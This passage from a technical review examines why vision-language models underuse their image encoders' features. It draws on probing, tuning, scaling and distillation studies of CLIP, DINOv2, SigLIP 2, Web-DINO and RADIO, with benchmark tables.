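This rule needs no training, and neither do the rules for the art-style and 3D object awareness tasks. The art-style rule compares overall texture statistics, and the answer for 3D object awareness is the picture whose class token is least like the others. Only the depth task, taken from CV-Bench, needed training. Fu and colleagues trained a small network on indoor scenes to turn patch tokens into a depth map, then compared the average depth inside the two marked boxes.

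The full models answered the same items as multiple-choice questions. All scores are percentages.

| Task | Guessing | DINOv2 alone | DINOv2 full model | CLIP alone | CLIP full model | SigLIP alone | SigLIP full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic correspondence | 25 | 53.6 | 22.5 | 38.4 | 29.7 | 39.1 | 30.4 |
| Low-level matching | 25 | 81.9 | 17.0 | 53.2 | 18.1 | 63.2 | 24.6 |
| Object affordance | 25 | 41.1 | 15.5 | 29.5 | 17.1 | 24.8 | 14.7 |
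| Depth order | 50 | 88.7 | 65.3 | 85.2 | 62.3 | 84.0 | 66.3 |
| Art style | 50 | 67.5 | 53.0 | 76.1 | 53.8 | 74.4 | 42.7 |
| 3D object awareness | 25–33 | 59.8 | 31.5 | 50.3 | 32.8 | 58.7 | 32.0 |

Every encoder did better alone than inside a full model, and the gap reached 65 points for DINOv2 on low-level matching. DINOv2 alone had the highest score on five tasks, but the model built on it came first on none.

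Fu and colleagues also gave the models a blank image. The CLIP model then scored 61.8% on depth, half a point less than with the real photographs. The names of the objects probably hint at which is closer. The photographs added 5.6 points for the DINOv2 model and 5.1 for the SigLIP model, so these two models used some of the depth information but left most of it unused.

The encoders differ much less on depth than the research on CLIP-blind pairs might suggest. CLIP's features supported 85.2% accuracy on questions about which object is closer, compared with 88.7% for DINOv2's. A vision-language model that uses CLIP answers 62.3% of these questions correctly. It does not need a second encoder to do better, because CLIP's tokens already contain the information needed to answer most of them.

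Fu and colleagues argue that the field may have preferred CLIP-style encoders too early, because full-model tests hide DINOv2's strengths. Their argument is fair for tasks on which every model is guessing, since the order of the scores is then mostly chance. It does not apply to reading text, where Tong and colleagues found CLIP far ahead of DINOv2, with scores well above zero.

Fu and colleagues found the same gap in InternVL, Phi-3-V and Qwen-VL, even though their developers had trained the encoders together with the language models. *Unlocking Dense Metric Depth Estimation in VLMs* (2026) shows that a lightweight network can produce a full depth map from a vision-language model's own image tokens. Yet in tests with constructed scenes, *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs* (2026) found that every open and commercial model it tested was close to chance at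 depth ordering and more sensitive to the wording of the question than to the picture.

### Features, prompt or language model

To find where the loss arises, Fu and colleagues then applied their rules for four of the tasks to the image tokens after the connector and after each layer of the language model. Accuracy mostly held up, so the information was still usable through nearly all of the model's layers. Accuracy fell most sharply in the last layer, for DINOv2 on object affordance and art style. Fu and colleagues suggest that this layer's features serve to produce the next word rather than to preserve visual information.

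A badly chosen prompt was not the main problem either. Fu and colleagues placed one, five or ten learned vectors in front of the question and trained them on 1,000 examples of each task, with the rest of the model frozen. One vector helped a little, and five or ten hardly helped more.

Fu and colleagues saw a larger effect when they trained one part of the model at a time. On most tasks, accuracy rose more when they tuned the language model than when they tuned the connector or the encoder. Before tuning, no attention layer or head consistently focused on the marked points, and tuning the language model improved this focus. The gains were smaller for 3D object awareness, perhaps because the training examples covered only some of the objects and settings in the test.

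Tuning also changed how the models distributed their answers. Fu and colleagues measured this by total variation distance. If $p_k$ is the share of questions to which the model answers $k$, and $q_k$ is the share for which $k$ is correct, then

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

A value of 0 means that the model uses each letter as often as it should.

| Task | Original model | Encoder tuned | Connector tuned | Language model tuned |
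|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic correspondence | 0.337 | 0.393 | 0.391 | 0.078 |
| Low-level matching | 0.494 | 0.500 | 0.364 | 0.121 |
| Object affordance | 0.521 | 0.593 | 0.391 | 0.190 |
| Depth order | 0.043 | 0.146 | 0.040 | 0.103 |
| Art style | 0.259 | 0.474 | 0.118 | 0.071 |
| 3D object awareness | 0.386 | 0.161 | 0.105 | 0.069 |

The original models strongly favoured certain letters, which helps explain why they scored 15% on a task where guessing gives 25%. Tuning the language model removed most of this bias. Tuning the connector also removed much of it on the last two tasks, although Fu and colleagues write that connector tuning does little. A low distance is not evidence of better visual perception, because random guessing would also give a value near 0 if the right answers were evenly spread. The rise in accuracy is therefore the more important result.

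*Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) also locates the bottleneck where vision meets language rather than in the encoders, though it studied a quite different skill. It tested whether models can judge the slant of a surface from its texture, and used linear probes on the vision modules of four models, including LLaVA-1.5 with CLIP and PaliGemma with SigLIP.

### How much a successful probe proves

A probe's task is easier than the full model's. In the matching tasks, Fu and colleagues' code is given the patches that contain the five points and is written to choose the most similar one. The language model has to find the points in the image, connect each with its letter and work out that it should compare them. The questions in LLaVA-1.5's training data are also about one image at a time, so these models had little practice with two. In the depth task, the small network was trained on measured depths,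 but the language model was not.

The tuning experiment answers much of this objection. If training only the language model improves its accuracy, with the encoder and connector frozen, the tokens it receives must already have contained useful information that it was not using. But this also suggests that its errors come less from missing visual information than from too little training in using it.

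A trained probe can also mislead by memorising its examples, a possible weakness of Gopinath and colleagues' rotation test. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) probes 14 frozen encoders, including CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP2. To guard against memorisation, it uses different objects for training and testing in most tasks. It also compares each score with those of probes trained on shuffled answers, which show how well a probe can do when there is no real relation to learn.

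A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the features may contain information that the probe can't extract. CLIP scores 53.2% on low-level matching, so its nearest token is often the wrong one, but a trained rule that weights some features more than others might still find the right point. DINOv2's lead on the matching tasks therefore shows that its features are easier to compare, not that CLIP's features lack the information.

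*VLMs Need Words* (2026) offers one explanation for why a language model would leave such features unused. In its tests, models matched things well when they had names and much worse when they didn't, even though probes found enough information in both cases. Teaching a model arbitrary names for new shapes closed much of the gap, apparently because the model turned each shape into a word and compared the words. Training directly on the matching task worked even better, without making the shapes easier to name. Low-level matching involves things that have no name, such as a point on a wall, so a model that depends on words would fail at it with any encoder.

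### Attention and drift inside the language model

Fu and colleagues found visual features largely intact inside the language model, but the supplement to *Unleashing the Intrinsic Visual Representation Capability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a CVPR 2026 paper, reports that they deteriorate steadily. Its experiments pair the language model Qwen2.5-7B with SigLIP2, CLIP or DINOv2 and track the image tokens through 28 layers. With all three encoders, the tokens become more alike in deeper layers, the model gives most of its attention to text, and the image features become less similar to those that entered the language model.

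The supplement measures drift by CKNNA, a score that compares two sets of features by their patterns of similarity. Its starting point is

$$\text{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\text{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K,K)\,\text{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

$K$ and $L$ are tables of similarities between every pair of items in each set, and HSIC measures how closely two such tables agree. CKNNA counts only pairs that are among each other's ten nearest neighbours. The score would stay at 1 if a layer only rotated all the features, so a falling score means that the neighbours have changed. The images came from MMVP.

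These measurements contradict Fu and colleagues' less directly than they seem to. Suppose the right point has a similarity of 0.6 to the reference and the best wrong one has 0.4. If a later layer raises these to 0.95 and 0.90, the tokens are much more alike, but the right point is still the most similar. The supplement treats the growing similarity as a loss of visual information, but the curves alone cannot establish that. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) even found that the best image features inside the language model did better on matching and on outlining objects than the features that entered it, though some of the visual information inside the model made perception worse.

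A small share of attention is also poor evidence that a model is ignoring the image, as Fan and colleagues' masking tests suggested. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that deeper layers attend to few image regions but reliably pick out the relevant ones, often even when the answer is wrong. In those cases the model located the right regions but did not use the information in them. Highlighting those regions while the model runs improved accuracy in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL without training.

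LaVer, the method proposed in the CVPR paper, hides some image tokens and trains the language model to predict their features. It also penalizes tokens for becoming too alike, because the model could otherwise reduce its loss by making all the features nearly the same. The table shows some results with a 7-billion-parameter language model. The MMVP scores count single questions, so guessing gives 50%.

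| Benchmark | CLIP | CLIP with LaVer | SigLIP2 | SigLIP2 with LaVer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMVP | 60.0 | 64.0 | 69.0 | 70.3 |
| CV-Bench 2D | 64.4 | 65.6 | 67.9 | 69.8 |
| ChartQA | 27.4 | 39.4 | 43.5 | 50.2 |
| Average of 17 benchmarks | 50.6 | 53.2 | 55.7 | 57.9 |

The encoders were frozen, so the improvement must come from better use of the same features. Judging by the training times in the supplement, LaVer lengthens the training stage that uses it by 10 to 13%, and the finished model does not need a second encoder. But the largest gains are on charts. On MMVP, the model with CLIP gained four points, or 12 questions out of 300, and the model with SigLIP2 gained only four questions.

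The size of the language model had a larger effect on MMVP. With CLIP and no LaVer, the score rose from 52.0 with 1.5 billion parameters to 55.0 with 3 billion and 60.0 with 7 billion. With SigLIP2, it rose from 60.7 to 65.0 and 69.0. The CLIP model with the smallest language model scored close to chance, so testing it alone would have made CLIP's features look less informative than they are.

A language model can sometimes make up for weak visual features. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) restricted how much CLIP's patch tokens could draw on one another in three vision-language models. The language model could largely recover the lost performance by combining the tokens itself. The test involved identifying objects and their parts, which are easy to describe in words, so its result is compatible with the poor results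 on matching unnamed points.

### Other encoders and position codes

If the language model is the bottleneck, changing the encoder should have only a limited and uneven effect. In *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models*, Alam, Murali and colleagues (2026) instead blame the encoder and the loss of layout, arguing that feeding image patches to the model as one long row discards the picture's two-dimensional structure. They trained LLaVA-1.5 models with four encoders: CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2, which learns by generating image patches and then text. They also tried each encoder with 2D-RoPE, a form of CoME-VL's rotary position embeddings that uses each patch's row and column.

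Each cell gives the score without and then with 2D-RoPE, in percent.

| Encoder | MMVP | CV-Bench 2D | TallyQA | CountBenchQA | VSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.7 / 51.3 | 49.0 / 44.3 | 70.7 / 65.4 | 46.8 / 29.0 | 55.8 / 57.2 |
| SigLIP | 43.3 / 50.7 | 41.2 / 42.5 | 67.2 / 61.6 | 58.1 / 48.3 | 54.9 / 57.7 |
| SigLIP2 | 42.7 / 48.0 | 44.2 / 41.5 | 68.4 / 64.6 | 53.2 / 40.2 | 52.7 / 56.5 |
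| AIMv2 | 51.3 / 56.0 | 46.6 / 43.2 | 71.0 / 69.0 | 73.9 / 71.9 | 56.2 / 60.3 |

With all four encoders, the position codes improved results on spatial relations (VSR) but worsened them on both counting tests. These results do not suggest that the codes improve spatial understanding in general. Counting may have gotten worse because the encoders had learned to work with their original position codes and the training run was too short for them to adjust to the new ones.

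The premise is also doubtful, because LLaVA-1.5 receives its patch tokens as a single sequence and still distinguished left from right almost perfectly in Li and colleagues' tests.

AIMv2 beat CLIP by 27 points on CountBenchQA but by only 0.3 on TallyQA, the other counting test. On MMVP and CV-Bench 2D, no replacement for CLIP beat the LLaVA-1.5 baseline. The baseline may have had an advantage, because LLaVA-1.5 normally takes 336-pixel images and Alam and colleagues trained their models at 256 pixels. The form of the answers may also have distorted the scores. LLaVA-1.5 scored 33.2% on GQA in this study, while Karamcheti and colleagues' very similar model scored 63.5%, and two of the MMVP scores are well below the 50% that guessing would give. Alam and colleagues did not test DINOv2, so their results are only indirect evidence about it.

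### Comparing and tracing across an image

Some questions require several pieces of visual information, each of which determines where to look for the next. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (Berman and Deng, 2025) calls this nonlocal visual reasoning and introduces three tests of it built from simple drawings.

- In object re-identification, the model sees an object made of two to six shapes and decides whether the same object appears in a second picture, possibly moved, turned or resized as a whole. In the wrong cases, one or more of the shapes have shifted on their own.
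- In the visual scavenger hunt, each shape in a grid carries a label naming another shape. The model starts at a given shape, follows two, three or four labels and reports the colour where it ends up.
- In circuit connections, the model follows a wire from a numbered port to a component.

A person scored 100% on the first two tests and 99.5% on the third. None of the models did significantly better than guessing on the standard version of object re-identification. Only o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly beat guessing on the scavenger hunt. Berman and Deng ran these tests in April and May 2025, so the scores don't describe current systems, but the pattern of errors still helps distinguish their causes.

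The individual steps of the scavenger hunt were easy: three models, including o4-mini, read the label on a single shape correctly in 20 out of 20 trials. Most models could find the first shape but then failed to follow the chain, and the weaker ones invented paths. Gemini 2.5 Pro made its mistakes in the middle of the search, when it confused a shape with a similar one nearby. About 30% of wrong turns lead to a label for a shape that isn't in the grid, which would alert a person to the mistake, but Berman and Deng saw no model go back and correct itself.

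A model can score well on the wire task without tracing the wires. When every wire had its own colour, the model could compare the colours at the two ends. When all wires had the same colour, the best score fell to 27%, compared with about 14% for guessing. Berman and Deng estimated that each extra crossing multiplied o4-mini's odds of a right answer by $e^{-0.72}$, or about 0.49, when the wires looked alike, and by $e^{-0.05}$, or about 0.95, when each had its own colour. This is consistent with a model that traces wires badly when it can't compare colours, although with such low accuracy it could also be using a cruder rule.

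An image encoder processes the picture once, usually without the question as input. The language model can return to the image tokens with every word it writes, so in principle it could do the scavenger hunt one label at a time. Tracing a wire is harder to put into words. A second encoder adds another description of each patch but doesn't carry out the steps of either task. It might make a step easier, for example if its tokens showed which patches belong to the same wire, but Berman and Deng did not vary the encoder.

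### Three causes of failure

A model can answer wrongly because the encoder dropped the feature, because the connector or the language model does not use it, or because the task requires looking at the image more than once. Each cause needs a different test.

| Cause | Evidence for it | What fusion can do |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is absent | Even well-trained probes on all of the encoder's patch tokens fail | Supply the feature, if the second encoder kept it |
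| The model does not use the feature | A probe succeeds, the full model fails, and training the language model helps | Little by itself, unless the second encoder presents the feature in a form that is easier to use |
| The task needs several looks | The model succeeds at each step separately and fails at the sequence | Reduce errors in single steps at best |

Fusion directly helps only when a feature is missing. The depth results belong mainly to the second row. MMVP's pairs probably belong to both the first and second rows, since Li and colleagues got more of them right by changing only the decoding method, but still got many wrong. Fu and colleagues conclude that combining encoders is unlikely to help because the encoder is not the bottleneck. That goes further than their evidence, which comes from tasks that encoders do well on. They also tested only models with one encoder, although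 they could have run the same six tasks on the fused models that Karamcheti and colleagues had already trained.

If the language model fails to use DINOv2's features because it never learned to, better-aligned training could change that, and the second encoder might then help much more than current scores suggest. *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling* (2025) supports part of this. It calls the gap between features and answers "a solvable alignment issue" and reports that light tuning can activate dormant abilities for questions about meaning, while complex relations require changes to the language model's own weights. It also found that training that explicitly improved the features for the relational tasks made the model fail when the prompt format changed.

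Karamcheti and colleagues' results on locating objects also fit the reply. Adding DINOv2 helped most on this task, and LLaVA-1.5's instruction data includes exercises in giving the coordinates of described objects. The data has no exercises in matching points between two pictures. DINOv2's features have their largest lead on that task, but the full model gains nothing from them there.

But better training would also help the language model use CLIP. DINOv2 led CLIP by 28.7 points on low-level matching, where Fu and colleagues used an untrained rule, but by only 3.5 points on depth, where they trained a network to read the features. The two tasks differ in other ways, but it is unclear how much of DINOv2's advantage would remain if a network were trained to use each encoder's features. A first test would be to train the same small network to match points, once on CLIP's tokens and once on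 DINOv2's. Tuning a CLIP-only model and a fused model on the same matching exercises would then show whether the result carries over to a language model.

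## Whether one better-trained encoder does the same job

Adding DINOv2 to CLIP brings in features that were learned without captions and from different images. CLIP learned from general web images, whereas about four fifths of DINOv2's 142 million images either come from ImageNet or were retrieved because they resemble ImageNet images. The fusion experiments cannot show which difference matters. In either case, developers could avoid running a second network by training one encoder, on better images if the images matter or with both objectives if the training objective matters.

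### The same web images with and without captions

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, trained two families of vision transformers on the same images. They used two billion image-caption pairs from the dataset behind MetaCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. The contrastive family learned from the images and captions, while Web-DINO learned from the images alone, using DINOv2's training code. Both families come in five sizes, from one to seven billion parameters, and each encoder was trained on every image once, at 224 pixels.

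They resized each frozen encoder's output to 576 tokens, connected it to the language model Llama-3 8B, and trained every vision-language model on the same Cambrian-1 data. In the table, "reading" is the average score on four text and chart benchmarks, and "vision-centric" is the average score on MMVP, RealWorldQA and the two halves of CV-Bench.

| Encoder size | Reading, contrastive | Reading, Web-DINO | Vision-centric, contrastive | Vision-centric, Web-DINO | MMVP pairs, contrastive | MMVP pairs, Web-DINO |
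|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 36.5 | 23.3 | 54.2 | 55.6 | 56 | 56 |
| 2 billion | 36.1 | 26.8 | 55.0 | 56.4 | 56 | 57 |
| 3 billion | 36.8 | 28.3 | 55.4 | 58.7 | 53 | 64 |
| 5 billion | 34.9 | 30.2 | 54.8 | 59.8 | 59 | 67 |
| 7 billion | 35.3 | 31.4 | 55.4 | 61.5 | 59 | 72 |

The contrastive encoders scored higher on the reading tests at every size, but their lead shrank from 13 points to 4 as the encoders got larger. On the vision-centric tests, Web-DINO's lead grew from 1.4 points to 6. Averaged over all 16 benchmarks, the largest Web-DINO scored 53.9 and the largest contrastive encoder 53.0. Fan and colleagues conclude that encoders trained without captions gain more from added size.

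At one billion parameters, about three times the size of the DINOv2 encoder in most fused models, the two families got the same number of MMVP pairs right. So when both were trained on the same pictures, leaving out the captions gave no advantage on CLIP-blind pairs until the encoders were much larger. The 13-pair lead at seven billion parameters is only about 1.5 times its standard error, but the steady rise across five sizes makes it more credible than a single comparison would.

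The contrastive family's flat scores may be partly due to short training. MetaCLIP's released ViT-G encoder is smaller than the seven-billion-parameter encoder but was trained on 12.8 billion examples instead of two billion. It scored three points higher than the larger encoder on the vision-centric tests, at 58.4.

Another comparison in the same data isolates the effect of the training images fairly well. DINOv2's largest encoder has the same architecture as the smallest Web-DINO, and both were trained on about two billion images, counting repeats. With 224-pixel input, DINOv2 scored 21.4 on reading and Web-DINO 23.3. On the vision-centric tests, DINOv2 scored 58.9 and Web-DINO 55.6, and DINOv2 got 71 MMVP pairs right to Web-DINO's 56. Training on web images therefore helped reading slightly at this size but didn't improve results on the vision-centric tests or MMVP. The match isn't exact,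 because DINOv2's training ended with a phase on larger images. MMVP's selection rule also favours DINOv2 over any other encoder.

The variety of training images still matters. When Fan and colleagues trained Web-DINO only on ImageNet's 1.28 million images, its scores were lower and did not rise with model size. But these encoders also received less training. They were trained for 300 passes through the images, or about 384 million views, which is less than a fifth of what the others received.

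### Learning to read without captions

More training closed most of the reading gap. Extending the seven-billion-parameter Web-DINO's training from two billion images to eight billion raised its reading score from 31.4 to 39.4. But its vision-centric score fell from 61.5 to 59.1, and its score on the 3D half of CV-Bench fell from 68.6 to 62.1.

Tests of the encoder without a language model show the same loss. A linear classifier that labels each pixel of ADE20k scored 49.1 on the features after the encoder had trained on two billion images and 42.1 after eight billion. The error in estimating depth from the features rose from 0.38 to 0.49. These measurements suggest that the encoder lost some local detail as it improved at recognizing text, although Fan and colleagues describe the vision-centric result as levelling off. A trade-off between recognizing text and keeping spatial detail can evidently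 arise within a single encoder trained without captions.

Fan and colleagues also tested whether the training images explain the gap in reading text, as Tong and colleagues had suspected. They used a small vision-language model to select those of the two billion images that contained readable text and, under a stricter filter, those that contained charts, tables or documents. They then trained two-billion-parameter encoders on each selection, always for two billion image views.

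| Training | Share of images used | General | Reading | Vision-centric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 100% | 72.2 | 36.1 | 55.0 |
| Web-DINO | 100% | 72.8 | 26.8 | 56.4 |
| Web-DINO, images with text | 50.3% | 73.0 | 33.2 | 55.6 |
| Web-DINO, charts and documents | 1.3% | 70.7 | 40.4 | 56.2 |

The strictest selection leaves about 26 million images, so the encoder trained on each one roughly 77 times. Without any captions, it learned to read better than the contrastive encoder, though most of this lead comes from charts and documents. It scored 47.5 against 32.8 on ChartQA, but the two were level on TextVQA and it was 3.5 points behind on OCRBench. The contrastive encoder trained only on the full collection, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have gained as much from the same selection.

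Training on a narrow set of images can also lower accuracy. The one-billion-parameter Web-DINO got 56 MMVP pairs right after training on all the images, but only 32 after training on charts and documents. The two-billion-parameter version showed no such drop.

The choice of self-supervised method matters too. Fan and colleagues trained MAE, which reconstructs hidden parts of images, on the same images as Web-DINO. MAE scored about 3 points higher than Web-DINO on reading tests at all four sizes they tried, but 3.2 points lower on the vision-centric tests at five billion parameters. Training without text therefore doesn't always produce Web-DINO's weakness in reading or its strength on spatial questions.

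### Finished encoders under the same training

Fan and colleagues also applied this procedure to released encoders. The versions of SigLIP and SigLIP 2 they tested have about 400 million parameters each, DINOv2 has about a billion, and Web-DINO, trained on eight billion images, has seven billion.

| Encoder | Pixels | Reading | Vision-centric | MMVP pairs | CV-Bench 2D | CV-Bench 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
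| DINOv2 | 224 | 21.4 | 58.9 | 71 | 65.9 | 66.1 |
| DINOv2 | 518 | 21.2 | 55.3 | 56 | 65.4 | 61.8 |
| SigLIP | 224 | 39.5 | 58.9 | 71 | 66.4 | 64.7 |
| SigLIP | 384 | 53.5 | 59.7 | 69 | 67.4 | 66.9 |
| SigLIP 2 | 224 | 42.1 | 58.1 | 66 | 69.9 | 64.2 |
| SigLIP 2 | 384 | 58.4 | 61.0 | 74 | 70.7 | 69.0 |
| Web-DINO | 224 | 39.4 | 59.1 | 69 | 70.5 | 62.1 |
| Web-DINO | 518 | 55.1 | 60.8 | 65 | 70.1 | 69.4 |

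SigLIP and DINOv2 got the same number of MMVP pairs right at 224 pixels, although the pairs were chosen partly using DINOv2. The standard error of the difference between two MMVP scores is about nine pairs, so chance could explain all the differences except DINOv2's low score at 518 pixels. A good contrastive encoder matches the best self-supervised ones on these tests with far fewer parameters, and is much better than DINOv2 at reading text in images. It was also trained on far more image views, about 45 billion for SigLIP against eight billion for Web-DINO.

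A second encoder could still help, because two encoders can each get 71 pairs right and fail on different ones. Fan and colleagues did not train a fused model, and none of their 16 benchmarks requires a model to give an object's coordinates, the task on which DINOv2 helped most in Karamcheti and colleagues' experiments.

### Seventy encoders, one recipe

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested many more encoders, using much smaller language models. They paired 70 encoders with Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B and SmolLM2-1.7B and trained all 210 combinations on LLaVA-1.5's data with the encoder frozen. Each cell below gives the average score over 11 benchmarks and the encoder's rank among the 70 for that language model. Each benchmark contributed up to 1,000 questions.

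| Encoder | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 | SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best SigLIP 2 version | 55.0 (1st) | 54.6 (1st) | 45.9 (2nd) |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 224 pixels | 49.8 (19th) | 47.8 (14th) | 40.5 (19th) |
| Web-DINO, 1 billion | 44.3 (36th) | 43.7 (27th) | 40.0 (21st) |
| DINOv2 ViT-G/14 | 44.4 (35th) | 40.5 (35th) | 35.0 (41st) |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 43.1 (41st) | 36.3 (55th) | 37.5 (28th) |
| DINOv3 ViT-L/16 | 36.9 (59th) | 39.5 (41st) | 36.6 (36th) |

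The top eight encoders with Qwen2.5 and the top nine with Qwen3 were all versions of SigLIP 2. With all three language models, the original CLIP from 2021 scored higher than every DINO model. DINOv3 did better than the similarly sized DINOv2 encoder with Qwen3 but worse with the other two. In CoME-VL, however, DINOv3 worked better than DINOv2 when combined with SigLIP 2, so an encoder's rank when used alone is a poor guide to its value as a second encoder.

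Reading text in images accounts for half of DINOv2's deficit. With Qwen2.5, its largest version scored 10.7 on TextVQA, while CLIP scored 32.6. The two were nearly equal on GQA, which tests reasoning about photographs (50.6 and 51.3), and on POPE (88.8 and 89.2). Image captioning also strongly affects the ranking, because two of the 11 benchmarks measure it and scores on one of them range from 6 to 86 across the encoders with Qwen2.5. ChartQA scores range only from 10 to 15. Encoders trained on captions have an obvious advantage on the captioning benchmarks. The 11 benchmarks include neither MMVP nor CV-Bench, and none tests object location.

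Yang and colleagues trained all these models to check RAVEL, their method for predicting how well an encoder will work with a given language model. RAVEL takes 1,000 images with captions. For image $i$, it finds the 100 most similar images according to the encoder, $N^v(i)$, and the 100 images whose captions are most similar according to the language model, $N^t(i)$. The score is the average overlap:

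$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N^v(i) \cap N^t(i)|}{k}, \qquad n = 1000,\; k = 100$$

Unrelated neighbours would overlap by about 10%. RAVEL rescales the features so that a few dominant directions don't determine which images count as similar, then compares images patch by patch. The rank correlation between its score and the measured performance was 0.82 with Qwen3, 0.90 with Qwen2.5 and 0.83 with SmolLM2. So an encoder tends to do well when it groups images the way the language model groups their captions. Contrastive training directly encourages this grouping.

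Fan and colleagues had similarly suggested that Web-DINO works well without captions because its features became more like a language model's as it trained on more images. But they measured that similarity following the earlier work that RAVEL refines, and in Yang and colleagues' tests the unrefined score had rank correlations of only 0.36 to 0.47 with performance. The explanation may be right, but that measurement supports it only weakly.

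An individual encoder's place in the ranking is not very reliable. SigLIP 2's ViT-L/16 at 512 pixels scored 54.5 with Qwen2.5, 39.2 with Qwen3 and 35.8 with SmolLM2. Its TextVQA score fell from 45.5 with Qwen2.5 to about 12 with the other two, though the same encoder at 384 pixels still scored 45.2 with Qwen3. The encoder can clearly represent text, so those two training runs must have failed to connect it to the language model. Karamcheti and colleagues saw a similar collapse in reading when they concatenated CLIP with DINOv2. Since it can also happen with a single encoder, their collapse may have had more to do with training than with a conflict between CLIP and DINOv2 features.

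The recipe also differs between encoders. Each takes images at its own preferred resolution, which helps the larger SigLIP 2 versions with small print. Yang and colleagues took features from the second-to-last layer of CLIP, MetaCLIP and SigLIP 2 but from the last layer of the self-supervised encoders. These differences are unlikely to explain a 20-point gap in reading, but they could change the ranking of encoders with similar scores.

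### Adding self-supervised losses to contrastive training

Part of SigLIP 2's design comes from DINO. Its developers kept SigLIP's sigmoid loss and added training signals for local detail. One of these signals follows *SILC* (2023), an earlier model that combined DINO's student-teacher loss with training on captions.

*SigLIP 2* (2025) combines it with a loss on individual patches:

1. For the first 80% of training, the encoder learns from captions, through the sigmoid loss and through a decoder trained with LocCa, a method for captions that include locations.
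2. The training code then copies the encoder's weights into a teacher and adds the two self-supervised losses.
3. In the first, the student's summary of a partial view has to match the teacher's summary of the full image.
4. In the second, the code hides half of the student's patches, and the student has to match the teacher's features at the hidden positions.

Writing $L_{\text{dec}}$ for the decoder's loss, $L_{\text{self}}$ and $L_{\text{patch}}$ for the two self-supervised losses, and $a$ and $b$ for fixed weights, the total in the last fifth of training is

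$$L = L_{\text{SigLIP}} + L_{\text{dec}} + \lambda\,(a\,L_{\text{self}} + b\,L_{\text{patch}})$$

The factor $\lambda$ is 0.25 for the smallest encoder, 0.5 for the ViT-L, 1 for the 400-million-parameter version and 0.5 for the largest. The developers chose these values to balance an image's overall meaning against its local detail. The caption losses use the original image and the self-supervised losses use additional, distorted views, so the encoder is never trained to match captions to distorted images.

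In tests by Fan and colleagues at 384 pixels, SigLIP 2 scored 43.5 on labelling the pixels of ADE20k images, compared with 39.5 for SigLIP and 49.0 for DINOv2. Its error in estimating depth was 0.524, compared with 0.582 for SigLIP and 0.344 for DINOv2. By these measures, SigLIP 2 closed about 40% of SigLIP's gap to DINOv2 in labelling and about a quarter in depth estimation. The true gap may be smaller, because DINOv2's training set includes a million images chosen to resemble ADE20k's and another million chosen to resemble those of the depth test.

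These gains did not reliably improve question answering. At 384 pixels, SigLIP 2 got five more MMVP pairs right than SigLIP, and its vision-centric average was 1.3 points higher. At 224 pixels, it got five fewer pairs right and its average was 0.8 points lower. Reading improved by 4.9 points at 384 pixels and 2.6 at 224, although none of the self-supervised losses targets text. DINOv2 still has much better features for depth than SigLIP 2, yet SigLIP 2 at 384 pixels scored higher than either version of DINOv2 on the 3D half of CV-Bench. This is consistent with Fu and colleagues' finding that the language model leaves most of the depth information unused.

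It is also unclear which of SigLIP 2's new losses caused any improvement. *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* (2025), a theoretical study, used the original SigLIP for its experiments because SigLIP 2's extra losses would have made it impossible to isolate the effect of the sigmoid loss. If SigLIP 2 locates objects better than SigLIP, the reason could be its location-aware decoder, which learns from text and teaches the encoder about location more directly than either self-supervised loss does.

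A direct test of whether fusion is needed would compare SigLIP 2 alone with SigLIP and DINOv2 together, using the same language model and data. CoME-VL has no version with SigLIP 2 alone, and Fan, Yang and their colleagues evaluated only single encoders.

### Copying several encoders into one

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of other networks, the teachers. RADIO, an encoder from Nvidia, applies this to the encoders that other developers combine by fusion. Its original teachers include CLIP, DINOv2 and the segmentation model SAM. The student processes an image once, and a small extra network for each teacher, called a head, translates the student's tokens into that teacher's features. In simplified form, the loss is

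$$L = \sum_k \lambda_k \sum_i d\big(h_k(s_i),\, t_{k,i}\big)$$

where $s_i$ is the student's token for patch $i$, $t_{k,i}$ is the matching token from teacher $k$, $h_k$ is the head, $d$ measures the difference and $\lambda_k$ sets the teacher's weight. A similar term covers the summary vectors. A vision-language model can then use the student alone, so it runs one encoder and receives one set of tokens.

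This changes the incentive that produces CLIP-blind pairs. Suppose that the student gives the same summary to images A and B. Its head for a teacher must then give the same output $h$ for both, and if $d$ is the squared distance, the smallest possible loss is

$$\min_h\left(\lVert h - t_A\rVert^2 + \lVert h - t_B\rVert^2\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert t_A - t_B\rVert^2$$

For vectors of length 1, this equals $1 - \cos\theta$. A pair at the limits of MMVP's selection rule has a cosine similarity of 0.95 in CLIP and 0.6 in DINOv2, so confusing the two images gives a loss of at least 0.05 with CLIP as the teacher and 0.4 with DINOv2. Using both teachers with equal weight raises the minimum loss to 0.45, nine times that with CLIP alone.

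The student has to fit all this into one token of limited width, which concatenation and interleaving do not require. It can also copy only information in its teachers' features. The weights on the teachers matter, as in additive mixing, because a teacher whose features have large values will dominate the loss unless the developers rescale them.

MoVE-KD makes distillation part of training the vision-language model itself. To reduce conflicts between teachers, it adds small trainable modules to the student encoder and a router that chooses among them for each input. It also gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for the image. Zhou and colleagues describe a related approach in DIVA and VLV, which transfer fine detail from image-generating models into a CLIP-based encoder. Generating an image requires these models to represent details that a caption would omit.

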